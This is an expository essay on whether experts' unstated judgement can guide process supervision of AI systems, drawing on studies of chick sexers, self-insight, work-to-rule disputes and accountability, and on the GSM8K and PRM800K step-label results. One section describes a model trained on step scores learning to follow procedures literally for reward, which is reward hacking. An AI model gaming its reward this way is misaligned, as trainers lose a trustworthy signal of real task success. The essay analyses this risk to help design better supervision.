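The novices' mistakes also changed. Before they read the sheet, their accuracy on individual photographs had a correlation of only 0.21 with the professionals' accuracy. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the two groups now found the same photographs hard. All five professionals misjudged one female because the camera angle made her hollow bead appear to bulge. They would be unlikely to make that mistake unless they too were relying on the shape.

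So the fact that skilled people have not stated a skill is poor evidence that it cannot be stated. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes during training, although Japanese researchers had found a visual basis for the task in the 1920s. Trainees learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their work. The right question came from an outsider with a theory of how people recognise shapes, and Carlson could answer it by drawing circles.

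The novices had not become chick sexers, however. They did not have to handle a chick or decide in half a second. The photographs also came from a collection meant to show rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The professionals were also at a disadvantage with photographs, because with a live bird they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape.

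The instructed novices' 89.8% accuracy is also not good enough. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer needed about 97.2% accuracy to break even, and one of the instructed novices would have owed the hatchery $2.67 for every hundred chicks. The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% in two or three months but had needed two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of that extra time learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that the general rule fails for these birds and that sexers match them to types they remember, much like the "ten thousand special cases" Feigenbaum complained about. Even so, Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that an album of labelled photographs could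 teach the rare types much faster.

When chick sexers disagreed about a bird, they could cut it open and look at its sex organs, a kind of check that many experts lack. Their confidence in what they saw came from having many mistakes corrected. Someone who grades the steps of a thirty-year forecast may feel just as sure, but has had far less chance to find out when that feeling is wrong.

### When to believe people about their own reasons

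An expert who gives a convincing but wrong explanation is harder to deal with than one who says "I don't know how I do it," because the admission warns the listener. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such mistaken explanations are very common. In one experiment, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and when asked directly they denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons fall back on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a choice, so an observer with the same theories could explain it just as well.

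Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that the stockings experiment shows much less than this. They take up an earlier objection that people look at the pairs from left to right and compare each with the one before. Someone who switches whenever the new pair is no worse will end up with the last one. That person was comparing quality and is right to say so. Newell and Shanks add that, by Nisbett and Wilson's reasoning, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

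This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, but it offers a supervisor little reassurance. The shoppers still believed that one of four identical pairs was better than the others, and nobody could have learned from their explanations that rearranging the pairs would change which one they chose.

More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine features listed for each option. They then asked people how much each feature had counted and compared the answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average per-person correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report,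 but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, described that person's method less accurately than the person did. However, these choices involved everyday preferences rather than skills that had become automatic through decades of practice.

What people can report about their thinking depends heavily on how and when they are asked. Newell and Shanks recommend asking during the task or straight after it, with the same information still in view, and asking about what the person actually considered. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued similarly in 1980 that people who explain themselves afterwards have forgotten part of what they did and fill in the rest with guesses, while people who think aloud as they work can report what they are attending to. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*,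 sets out the conditions they attached. The task must have several steps, so that there are intermediate thoughts to report, and the instructions must not draw attention to anything the person would otherwise have ignored. Under these conditions, thinking aloud may slow people down, but it should not change how they think.

Ericsson and Simon themselves say that the think-aloud method does not work for automatic processes or for recognition, where the answer arrives in a single step. Someone solving an equation can think aloud usefully, but a chick sexer would have little to report besides "male". Expert judgement often combines step-by-step reasoning with recognition. A physician may work through a diagnosis in stages and also recognise at a glance that the patient looks worse than yesterday, but a transcript will properly capture only the stages.

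Asking for reasons can damage the judgement. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, which Harries describes, untrained judges who had to analyse their reasons agreed less with experts than did judges who only gave their verdicts. Experienced judges may well be less affected. But the result is a reason to hesitate before requiring an expert to justify every step label, even though labels without reasons are harder for others to check.

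### Picking out one's own policy

If stating one's reasons is unreliable, perhaps people can recognise a correct statement of them. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They used a technique called judgement analysis, which estimates what matters to a person from a long series of that person's decisions. The analyst fits an equation of the form

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

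where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted judgement, each $x$ is a piece of information about the case, and each $b$ is the weight that best fits the decisions. The set of weights is the person's "policy". The analyst also asks people to rate the importance of each piece of information, and compares these ratings with the weights. People usually claim to use more information than they do, overstating minor factors and understating the one or two that really move them.

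In the 1989 study, 40 students judged 115 job offers, each described by 19 facts. Their ratings correlated poorly with their weights, averaging 0.20 for ratings made before the task and 0.44 for those made after. Reilly and Doherty then showed the students an array of policies and asked them to find their own. The students did far better than chance, which Reilly and Doherty called an "astonishing degree of insight". The 1992 study found the same with students assessing possible room-mates on 6 or 12 features.

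Harries repeated the test with 32 British family doctors, who had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. About ten months later, each doctor saw twelve bar charts of prescribing policies, one their own and the rest from colleagues, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. Guessing would have included the right chart a quarter of the time. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart, and 7 of them ranked it first, where guessing would have produced two or three. For drugs to prevent migraine, 12 of 30 included it. In a small test on hormone replacement therapy, only 1 of 8 did.

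The doctors' results give some reason to doubt the common reading that people recognise more of their own policy than they can state, and Harries was not convinced by it. For the cholesterol drugs, the doctors' stated ratings already correlated at roughly 0.65 with their weights, so a doctor could have found the right chart by picking the one closest to the description they would have given anyway. The doctors who found their own charts were not significantly better at stating their policies than those who did not. Doctors may also have favoured the chart that looked most like good practice, whether or not it matched how they prescribed.

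However, the doctors did no better when they looked for charts of the importance ratings they had stated themselves. They found those in 18 of 30 cases for the cholesterol drugs and 12 of 30 for migraine. So a pattern that a computer had extracted from their decisions, and that they had never put into words, was about as familiar to them as their own stated ratings. To pick out their own policy, they also had to know how it differed from everyone else's. Doctors agreed with one another more about migraine, and they had more trouble finding their own charts there. The students' results are harder than the doctors' to explain as matching a chart to a stated policy, since their stated ratings were so far off. The students, at least, could probably recognize somewhat more of their policies than they could state, but the two tests use different scales, so it is hard to say how much more.

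The gap in the ratings may be partly a fault of the test. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers compare two models of the judge, one inferred from decisions and one elicited by questions, and either may be wrong. A doctor might use body weight and blood pressure interchangeably, because in real patients they tend to go together. If the imaginary patients in the test have one without the other, the equation will give each a moderate weight while the doctor rates both as very important. Better questions also help. In structured interviews with 19 flight instructors, 12 described policies that predicted their judgements better than the statistical weights did.

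The students and doctors recognised a description of their own judgement, which is different from recognising good work. This suggests that experts could help with process supervision in ways other than marking steps. A developer could draft several marking schemes, some of them inferred from an expert's past decisions, and ask the expert which comes closest to how they judge. Carlson did something similar when he approved the sketch of the two beads. The developer would still need to test the chosen scheme on new cases, because the expert might have picked the one that sounded most respectable.

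## Work-to-rule: following written procedures exactly

Surgeons and chick sexers leave a great deal out when they explain their work. Industrial disputes show roughly what happens when people follow such incomplete instructions. In a work-to-rule, employees in a dispute stay at work but do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more. Output falls, and the employer has trouble disciplining people for obeying its own rules. The French call this a *grève du zèle*, or strike of zeal.

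Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, uses work-to-rule as evidence that all organised work relies on *mētis*, his Greek term for practical knowledge that comes only from experience. According to legend, for example, Native Americans taught the settlers of New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac's fixed planting date might suit one valley but not the hills above it. Scott calls formal order "parasitic on informal processes" which it cannot create by itself. On this view, a work-to-rule removes the informal processes and shows how badly the rules work alone. He argues that the planners of grand government schemes that failed, such as Soviet collective farms and the planned villages of Tanzania, also left out *mētis*.

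Scott also makes the much stronger claim that these informal practices "could never be codified". A fall in output shows at most that nobody had yet codified them, and Scott himself notes that a botanist could restate the oak-leaf rule in terms of soil temperature. Output might also fall for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Workers in a dispute want it to fall and may try less hard. Employers also write some rules for safety, or to avoid blame after an accident, without expecting anyone to apply them in full every day.

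### Air traffic controllers and railway workers

The 1968 slowdown by American air traffic controllers was close to a strict work-to-rule. On 3 July their new union, PATCO, declared "Operation Air Safety" and ordered members to comply with the official separation standards for aircraft, according to Airways' *The PATCO is decertified*. EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* describes a "work by the book" slowdown in New York, which began after controllers decided that congestion had become critical. The government had hired no new controllers between 1964 and 1968, although traffic was growing fast. *Unfriendly skies*, an account on a labour-movement website, says controllers had been breaking the government's safety rules to prevent delays.

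If so, the slowdown is poor evidence that the standards left out some knowledge. Keeping aircraft further apart means handling fewer of them per hour, and the officials who set the distances could have predicted that. Experienced controllers may have known when a smaller gap was safe, but they may also have been taking risks that had not yet caused an accident. A count of late flights cannot show whether the smaller gaps were safe, because it leaves out the collisions that the standards exist to prevent.

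The British rail dispute of 1972 was not a strict work-to-rule, although the press and Parliament called it one, because the unions also banned overtime and work on Sundays and rest days. About 300,000 railway workers began the slowdown at midnight on Sunday 16 April, having refused a 12% pay rise and claimed 16%. Papers Past's *Railwaymen told to hold ballot*, a newspaper report from that week, mentions thousands of stranded rush-hour travellers. On a railway that relied on overtime, the bans alone would have reduced the number of trains.

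In May of that year, the Court of Appeal found in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* that the workers had also been selective about which rules they followed. They took some rules unreasonably literally, such as the one about making sure that the engine was in order, and ignored another that required every effort to keep the trains moving and prevent avoidable delay. Nobody who followed the whole rulebook could have behaved this way, but the rule against avoidable delay leaves workers to judge which delays are avoidable.

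Lord Denning, one of the three judges, held that railwaymen had to read the rules according to "the way they have been applied in practice", so a driver who took too long inspecting his engine was breaking his contract. When a peer asked in the House of Lords whether working normally meant ignoring the safety rules, the government's spokesman replied that railwaymen should see them "observed as they always are observed" (Hansard, 1972). Both the court and the government wanted the rules followed as was customary, and a new driver would presumably have had to learn from colleagues how long an inspection should take.

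Time reported a larger effect from another British rail slowdown, over a 9% pay claim. For several days, about half the country's passenger trains ran late or not at all while workers followed all 240 regulations in the rulebook. Guards counted the contents of the first-aid kits, which is worth doing occasionally but not whenever a train is waiting to leave. These workers also refused overtime, and drivers stopped trains between stations for 25-minute tea breaks, so nobody can tell how much of the disruption came from the rules.

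### Caterpillar's second-hand bulldozers

At Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, a work-to-rule was official union policy but only one part of the dispute. The United Auto Workers' contract expired in September 1991, and the union did not ratify a new one until March 1998. Workers struck from November 1991 to April 1992 and again from June 1994 to December 1995. During the second strike, the company ran its plants with office staff, new hires, temporary workers and the third of union members who crossed the picket lines. Between the strikes, members worked without a contract, and union leaders began a campaign in which members followed orders precisely and took no initiative. In Scott's account, the workers gave up the quicker methods they had devised and went back to the engineers' inefficient procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

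Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, looked for the damage in the second-hand market. By the time a bulldozer reaches an auction, its owners have had years to discover faults that the factory could not see. Mas, an economist, used records of more than 48,000 Caterpillar machines sold at auction between 1994 and 2002. The company also built many of its models abroad, mainly in Europe and Japan, away from the American dispute. Mas could therefore compare American and foreign machines of the same model, built in the same year and auctioned in the same year. In simplified form, the equation was

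$$\ln p = \alpha_c + \theta\, US + \delta\,(US \times D) + \text{other controls}$$

where $p$ is the auction price and $\alpha_c$ is the general price level for machines that share a model, production year and auction year. $US$ is 1 for a machine built in the United States and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is 1 for a machine built during the dispute. So $\theta$ measures the usual premium for an American machine, and $\delta$ measures how much the dispute changed it.

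Mas estimated $\delta$ at about −0.05, a discount of roughly 5%, or $4,000 on an average machine. Over about 100,000 machines, that came to at least $400 million. Independent appraisers also gave these machines lower ratings, and owners resold them about 30% more often. The discount depends on the close matching, and a looser comparison found none. Mas attributes the difference between the two comparisons to production cuts, which made American machines scarcer and held up their prices. Output at the American plants fell by about 12% relative to the foreign ones, but the two strikes could account for that.

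The discount applied to machines from nearly the whole dispute, so it cannot be due only to inexperienced people filling in during the strikes. Mas thinks workers put in less effort where managers would find it hardest to notice, but acknowledges that the exact mechanism is uncertain. One example is tightening bolts, since a loose bolt does not hold the parts together and an overtightened one can break. If the procedure specified the correct torque, a worker who tightened bolts carelessly was disobeying it. So some of the lost quality may have come from breaking the rules, which is the opposite of Scott's explanation.

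Evidence from the tyre maker Firestone also points towards reduced effort, rather than lost know-how, as the main cause of poor quality during disputes. NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* summarises a study by Krueger and Mas of a plant that used replacement workers during a strike. Defects peaked just before the strike and again when the strikers came back. If lost know-how were the main problem, the replacement workers would be expected to have made the worst tyres. This was not a work-to-rule, but it shows how much quality can suffer in a dispute even when experienced workers are present.

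### Repair technicians who ignored the manual

The workers in these disputes had a reason to want poor results, so the disputes don't show whether those results came from missing knowledge or withheld effort. Xerox's photocopier technicians had no such reason; they took pride in fixing their customers' machines, and to do so they regularly departed from the manual. The anthropologist Julian Orr, who worked at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, studied them in the 1980s, and Brand retells his research at length in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

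The manual consisted largely of decision trees, in which the result of each test led to another test or to a part to replace. Xerox adopted this format after the Vietnam War, when the supply of military-trained technicians ran out and the company planned to hire less skilled people. It deliberately left out most of the explanation of how the machines worked, just as MYCIN's developers deliberately left out the reasons for some of its rules.

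One technician told a story about dicorotrons, the copier parts that managed the electric fields that produced the copy. A short circuit in a dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a better board that survived the short, but now the copier crashed and displayed the error code E053. The manual's instructions for E053 listed components to replace, but not the dicorotrons. The technician and a colleague looked for the fault for four hours. They found it only because they kept running the machine until it crashed with a second, intermittent code, F066, and the instructions for that code led them directly to the dicorotrons.

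The copier repair is a much clearer case than the disputes, because both technicians were trying to fix the machine and neither was applying a safety rule too strictly. The E053 procedure lacked a fact about the new board, so someone could have followed every instruction correctly and left the customer with a broken copier.

Researchers at the Palo Alto centre thought that technicians who stuck to the manual would have "drained Xerox of customers", although nobody tested this. But managers equated good service with following the manual. One technician kept his manual free of notes, which might have suggested nonstandard service, and wrote his tips for difficult faults on a separate sheet. A researcher called this keeping "two sets of books", one for quality inspectors and one for doing the job well. An inspector who checked only the manual would have learned little about how the technician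 repaired copiers.

Much of what the manual lacked could be written down. The researchers first built an expert system to diagnose faults, but in 1991 technicians told them that it covered only common problems that everybody could already fix. They then built Eureka, a database of technicians' tips. Each tip stated a problem, its cause and a solution, and experienced colleagues checked it before publication. One tip advised loading a certain coated paper with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught".

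In an early trial in France, 40 technicians used Eureka and 40 similar technicians did not. After two months, parts costs and service times were both about 10% lower in the Eureka group. The trial was small and run by Eureka's designers, but its result is hard to reconcile with Scott's claim that such know-how could never be codified. Still, there was always more to write down. Within a year of the national launch, French technicians were adding about one approved tip a day because the machines kept failing in ways nobody had anticipated.

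### Rewarding a model for following the steps

The E053 fault shows that a written procedure can leave out something competent work requires, and that workers can follow it perfectly and still get a poor result. Neither the fault nor the disputes can show how often this happens or how much it worsens results. Measuring that would require comparing willing workers who follow a procedure exactly with others who are free to depart from it. Psychologists have run related experiments in which some people must justify how they reached a decision and others are accountable only for the outcome.

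If a developer turned the E053 instructions into a marking scheme for an AI system that repairs copiers, the system would earn full marks for replacing each listed component in order, even though this wouldn't fix the machine. It would lose marks for repeatedly restarting the copier to see whether another code appeared, unless the marker understood why this was worth doing. An experienced technician probably would, which is a good reason to let markers depart from the scheme.

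Unlike the railwaymen, a model in training has no pay claim and nothing to gain from disruption, so we can learn little about process supervision from the losses caused by workers deliberately trying less hard. But a model will still learn to follow steps literally and uselessly if that earns the highest score, which is a form of reward hacking. It may also be harder to catch than the railwaymen were. Someone who watched a single driver inspect his engine might have thought he was just being careful, but Lord Denning could rely on the men's motive, because their unions were openly trying to disrupt the railway.

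Trainers can also revise step scores, probably more easily than a railway could renegotiate its rulebook. If the repair system keeps leaving copiers broken, the developer can add checking the dicorotrons to the list of scored steps. But someone has to notice the failure first, and a jammed copier is much easier to notice than an error in a thirty-year forecast.

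## Experiments on judging people by how they decide

When output falls in a work-to-rule, it is hard to tell whether the rules are bad or the workers are unwilling. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving cooperative people the same task and varying only what they will have to answer for. Under *process accountability*, people expect to justify how they made their judgements, whether or not the judgements are right. Under *outcome accountability*, they expect to be scored on accuracy and not asked about their methods. These experiments are the closest human tests of process supervision, but in the main ones participants also learned the correct answers as they went along, so even those who had to justify their judgements could learn from outcomes.

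### The early case for process

In an influential 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. Those under process accountability made more consistent and better calibrated judgements than those under outcome accountability. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability, like shouting "get a hit" to a batter, gave people a reason to do well but no guidance.

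The benefit was limited. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability did not make the judgements more accurate overall. It also led people to use irrelevant information more often.

Part of the difference may arise because outcome accountability makes judgments worse. *Contingencies*, De Langhe's 2011 dissertation on how people learn from experience, describes a 1986 experiment in which people guessed from three grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them that guessing "honours" for anyone with at least two A's would be right 70% of the time. People judged and paid on accuracy were more likely to abandon this rule, apparently hoping to beat it, and did worse than people with no such incentive.

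### When features add up and when they interact

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, argued that whether process accountability works better than outcome accountability depends on the task. Most researchers at the time thought it was simply better. In the paper's first study, 131 students learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed only in colour, shape and number of buttons, which made eight possible phones. Each student made 120 predictions on a scale from 0 to 8 and saw the right answer after each one. Half expected an interview about how they had made their predictions, and the other half expected a score for accuracy. All the students agreed in writing that other students and their instructors could see their evaluation.

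For some students, popularity followed an additive rule:

$$A = 1 + 3c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3$$

Each $c$ stands for one feature and is either 1 or 0, such as red or blue. For the others, it followed an interactive rule, which bends the additive score into an arch:

$$I = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(A - 4)^2$$

The researchers also added some random variation to both. Without it, the eight phones scored as follows:

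| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Additive rule | Interactive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose $c_1$ is colour, with red as 1. Under the additive rule, a red phone is always 3 points more popular than the same phone in blue. Under the interactive rule, red adds 6 points if the other two features are both 0 and subtracts 6 if they are both 1. Averaged over all the phones, none of the three features makes a difference, so a student who tried to work out the effect of each feature separately would find no effect.

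De Langhe and colleagues distinguish two ways of making such predictions. An expert using *cue abstraction* learns a rule for what each feature contributes and adds up the contributions, reasoning, for example, that a new phone has a long battery life but awkward software, so it should sell moderately well. An expert using *exemplar memory* compares the new case with remembered ones, such as a similar phone that sold moderately well. Exemplar memory can work whether or not the features interact, as long as similar cases have similar outcomes, but adding up contributions fails when they do interact. De Langhe and colleagues predicted that people who expected to justify themselves would work harder at finding rules but would not remember cases any better.

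Consistent with this, students who expected an interview made smaller errors under the additive rule than those who expected an accuracy score, by about 0.2 points. Under the interactive rule, there was no significant difference. A second study with 87 students found the same pattern, with average errors on a ten-point additive task of 2.46 for those expecting an interview and 2.73 for those expecting a score. In that study, expecting an interview helped only students who did poorly on a test of abstract reasoning. Those who did well predicted equally well under either kind of accountability, presumably because they looked for rules anyway.

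The third study, with 86 students, used only an additive rule and tried to identify how each student was thinking. The students trained on 11 of 16 possible phones. The researchers fitted one mathematical model of rule use and another of memory for cases to each student's predictions, then checked how well each model matched that student's predictions for the five phones left out of training. Process accountability again reduced errors, from 1.71 to 1.38. It also improved the rule model's fit, but only among students who did not describe themselves as analytical thinkers. It had no detectable effect on the memory model's fit.

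This is reasonable evidence that having to justify themselves encourages people to use rules they can put into words. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on judgement that relies on remembered cases, because the students barely learned the interactive task. Their average error in the first study was 2.35, and someone who answered 4.7 for every phone would have done about as well. The second study has the same problem. The students improved with practice, but most probably had too little skill for process accountability to help or harm.

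### Justifying a judgement that comes from memory

Hoffmann and colleagues chose an interactive task that people could learn. In Berlin, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were on a scale from 0 to 50. They based their estimates on the length of the bugs' legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They practised on 25 bugs, ten times each, and saw the right answer after every estimate. One group also had to explain 20 of their 250 estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them, but didn't know in advance which 20. Better explanations improved their chance of winning a voucher.

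People who had to explain their judgements did not rely less on memory for cases or make larger errors. The memory model best described 24 of these 49 people and 27 of the 48 in a control group, and the groups were about equally accurate. This counts against the idea that demanding reasons pushes people away from judgement they cannot easily explain. In a second experiment, with 110 people and an additive rule, explaining did not help either. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have favoured process accountability because outcome accountability was harmful. However, they paid everyone for accuracy on every estimate, which may have mattered more to people than the occasional explanation.

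The more worrying result for process supervision is that the amount of information in people's explanations had almost no relation to their accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues rated each person's explanations for how much information they contained, and the correlation between these ratings and accuracy was −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. A trainer who rewarded the fullest explanations would have learned very little about who was good at judging bugs.

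### Ten months of forecasting

Both of these research teams studied students or paid volunteers for a single session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, the forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June. They all first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting habits, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on process, accuracy, or both equally.

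The process score was much closer than an end-of-session interview to the feedback an AI developer might give. Half of it was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, including updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who read each written explanation without seeing the probability and rated how useful it was and how well it applied the course. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation.

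Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers it is

$$B = 2(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 75% to an event that happened would score 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table shows the scores for each group's averaged forecasts, along with how often a reader changed their own forecast after seeing an explanation from that group.

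| Scored on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Individual forecasters in the process and accuracy groups did equally well on questions early in the season, but those scored on accuracy did better on later ones. The overall difference between individuals was small, and it was not significant on one of the two measures of accuracy. Individuals scored on both process and accuracy were about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone.

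Chang and colleagues think that people scored on accuracy felt freer to try new approaches and learn what worked. Those people may also have had better information, because they received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed. People in the process group learned how events turned out but did not see their own accuracy scores until the season ended.

The process score may also have been flawed. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. One possible reason is that weaker forecasters do not necessarily improve by adopting the habits of good ones. Deliberate gaming is a less likely explanation for the half of the score based on behaviour, because the researchers did not tell forecasters exactly which behaviour counted.

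The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. Chang and colleagues had expected this because people who must defend their thinking have a reason to put tacit knowledge into words. When readers changed their forecasts, 85% of the changes were improvements, and the typical improvement was the same size whichever group wrote the explanation. So in this tournament, persuasive explanations usually did not mislead readers. But the raters had no stake in the outcome of the experiment, and the writers had only a few months to learn what raters liked. A model trained on millions of ratings would have far more opportunity to learn this.

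Results elsewhere are mixed. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) found that a focus on process improved decisions about which projects to fund. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that one of the tournament's organisers supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

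### Two conditions for trusting intuition

None of these experiments began with experts whose unstated judgement was already good. To decide when such judgement deserves trust, two psychologists with opposite reputations spent several years comparing notes. Gary Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters, and Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their joint paper of 2009, adopt the view that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory. They conclude that it becomes reliable under two conditions:

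1. The environment is regular enough that the available signs really do indicate what is happening or what will happen next.
2. The person has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in which to learn those signs.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

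An environment can be regular and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better play wins more often over time. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so made his predictions come true.

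The conditions are useful because an outsider can check them without asking experts to explain themselves. Asking experts how sure they are is a poor substitute. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is weak.

### When there are no outcomes to learn from

These conditions create a dilemma for process supervision. Experts can develop good unstated judgement where outcomes arrive quickly, but a trainer then needs them less because the trainer can check the AI system's answers directly. When outcomes take thirty years or never arrive, the trainer depends on experts who have had little chance to discover which of their hunches are wrong.

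Experts' ability to recognise good steps that they cannot explain does not solve this problem. If nothing has ever corrected an expert's sense of a good step, a model that learns it perfectly may learn only the expert's prejudices. This is a realistic worry for long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, in which highly educated specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

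Process supervision can still be useful despite this dilemma. A trainer may want it even where outcomes are available, to prevent reward hacking, and experts' judgement may be excellent in those cases. Many steps in a long-range forecast can also be checked today, such as whether the forecaster has misread a vaccine trial. The difficulty is with steps such as deciding how much weight the trial deserves against everything else, where an expert's feel for the subject matters most.

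### Whether skill carries over

One reply is that experts may carry over skill from related tasks that do provide feedback. Someone with a good record on one-year forecasts might be a better judge of a thirty-year forecast than someone without such a record, even though nobody can yet score the longer forecast.

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. They call this "fractionated expertise". Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced.

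These examples show that skill at one task does not guarantee skill at a related one, but they don't show that skill never carries over. Hail may be harder to predict, and share prices may be almost impossible to predict. A proper test of the reply would compare experienced and inexperienced people on the harder task. Tetlock's comparison with newspaper readers does this, but Kahneman and Klein themselves think long-term political forecasting is impossible. If they are right, no skill could have helped.

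The experiments on accountability offer some support for the reply when new cases are similar to earlier ones. After training, Hoffmann and colleagues gave their participants 15 new bugs without feedback. In the interactive task, the control group's average error fell from 9.5 to 5.1 during training and was 5.5 on the new bugs, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. People who relied on remembered cases did better on the new bugs than people who relied on rules. In the tournament, forecasters scored on accuracy extended their lead on later questions about different events, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of general learning.

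However, the same formula determined how poisonous the old and new bugs were, and the forecasters received feedback throughout. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold with more varied tasks or less feedback. A thirty-year forecast differs from a one-year forecast in both respects, and the signs that help someone forecast one year ahead may be useless for forecasting thirty years ahead.

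Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse questions outside their competence, and attribute this to the clear feedback and direct consequences of error in those fields. A trainer could let such experts leave a step unmarked when it falls outside their competence. This would work less well with financial professionals or intelligence analysts, whose successes on short-term questions can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A trainer could give them old cases whose outcomes the trainer knows but they do not, and check whether the steps they approve tend to come from the forecasts that proved right.

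## PRM800K: human labels for steps in mathematics

Mathematics is much better suited to process supervision than thirty-year forecasting is. The trainer usually has an answer key, and people who know the subject can check most lines of a solution without waiting to see where it leads. Two research teams compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, the first using grade-school word problems and the second using competition problems. The second team also collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that became the standard example of successful human step supervision.

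### Right answers from wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comparison of the two kinds of feedback, which was run at DeepMind. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. In one example of a trace error, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

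For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then picked one, either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model.

| How the model learned | How researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human working | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
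| Imitating human working | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human working | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

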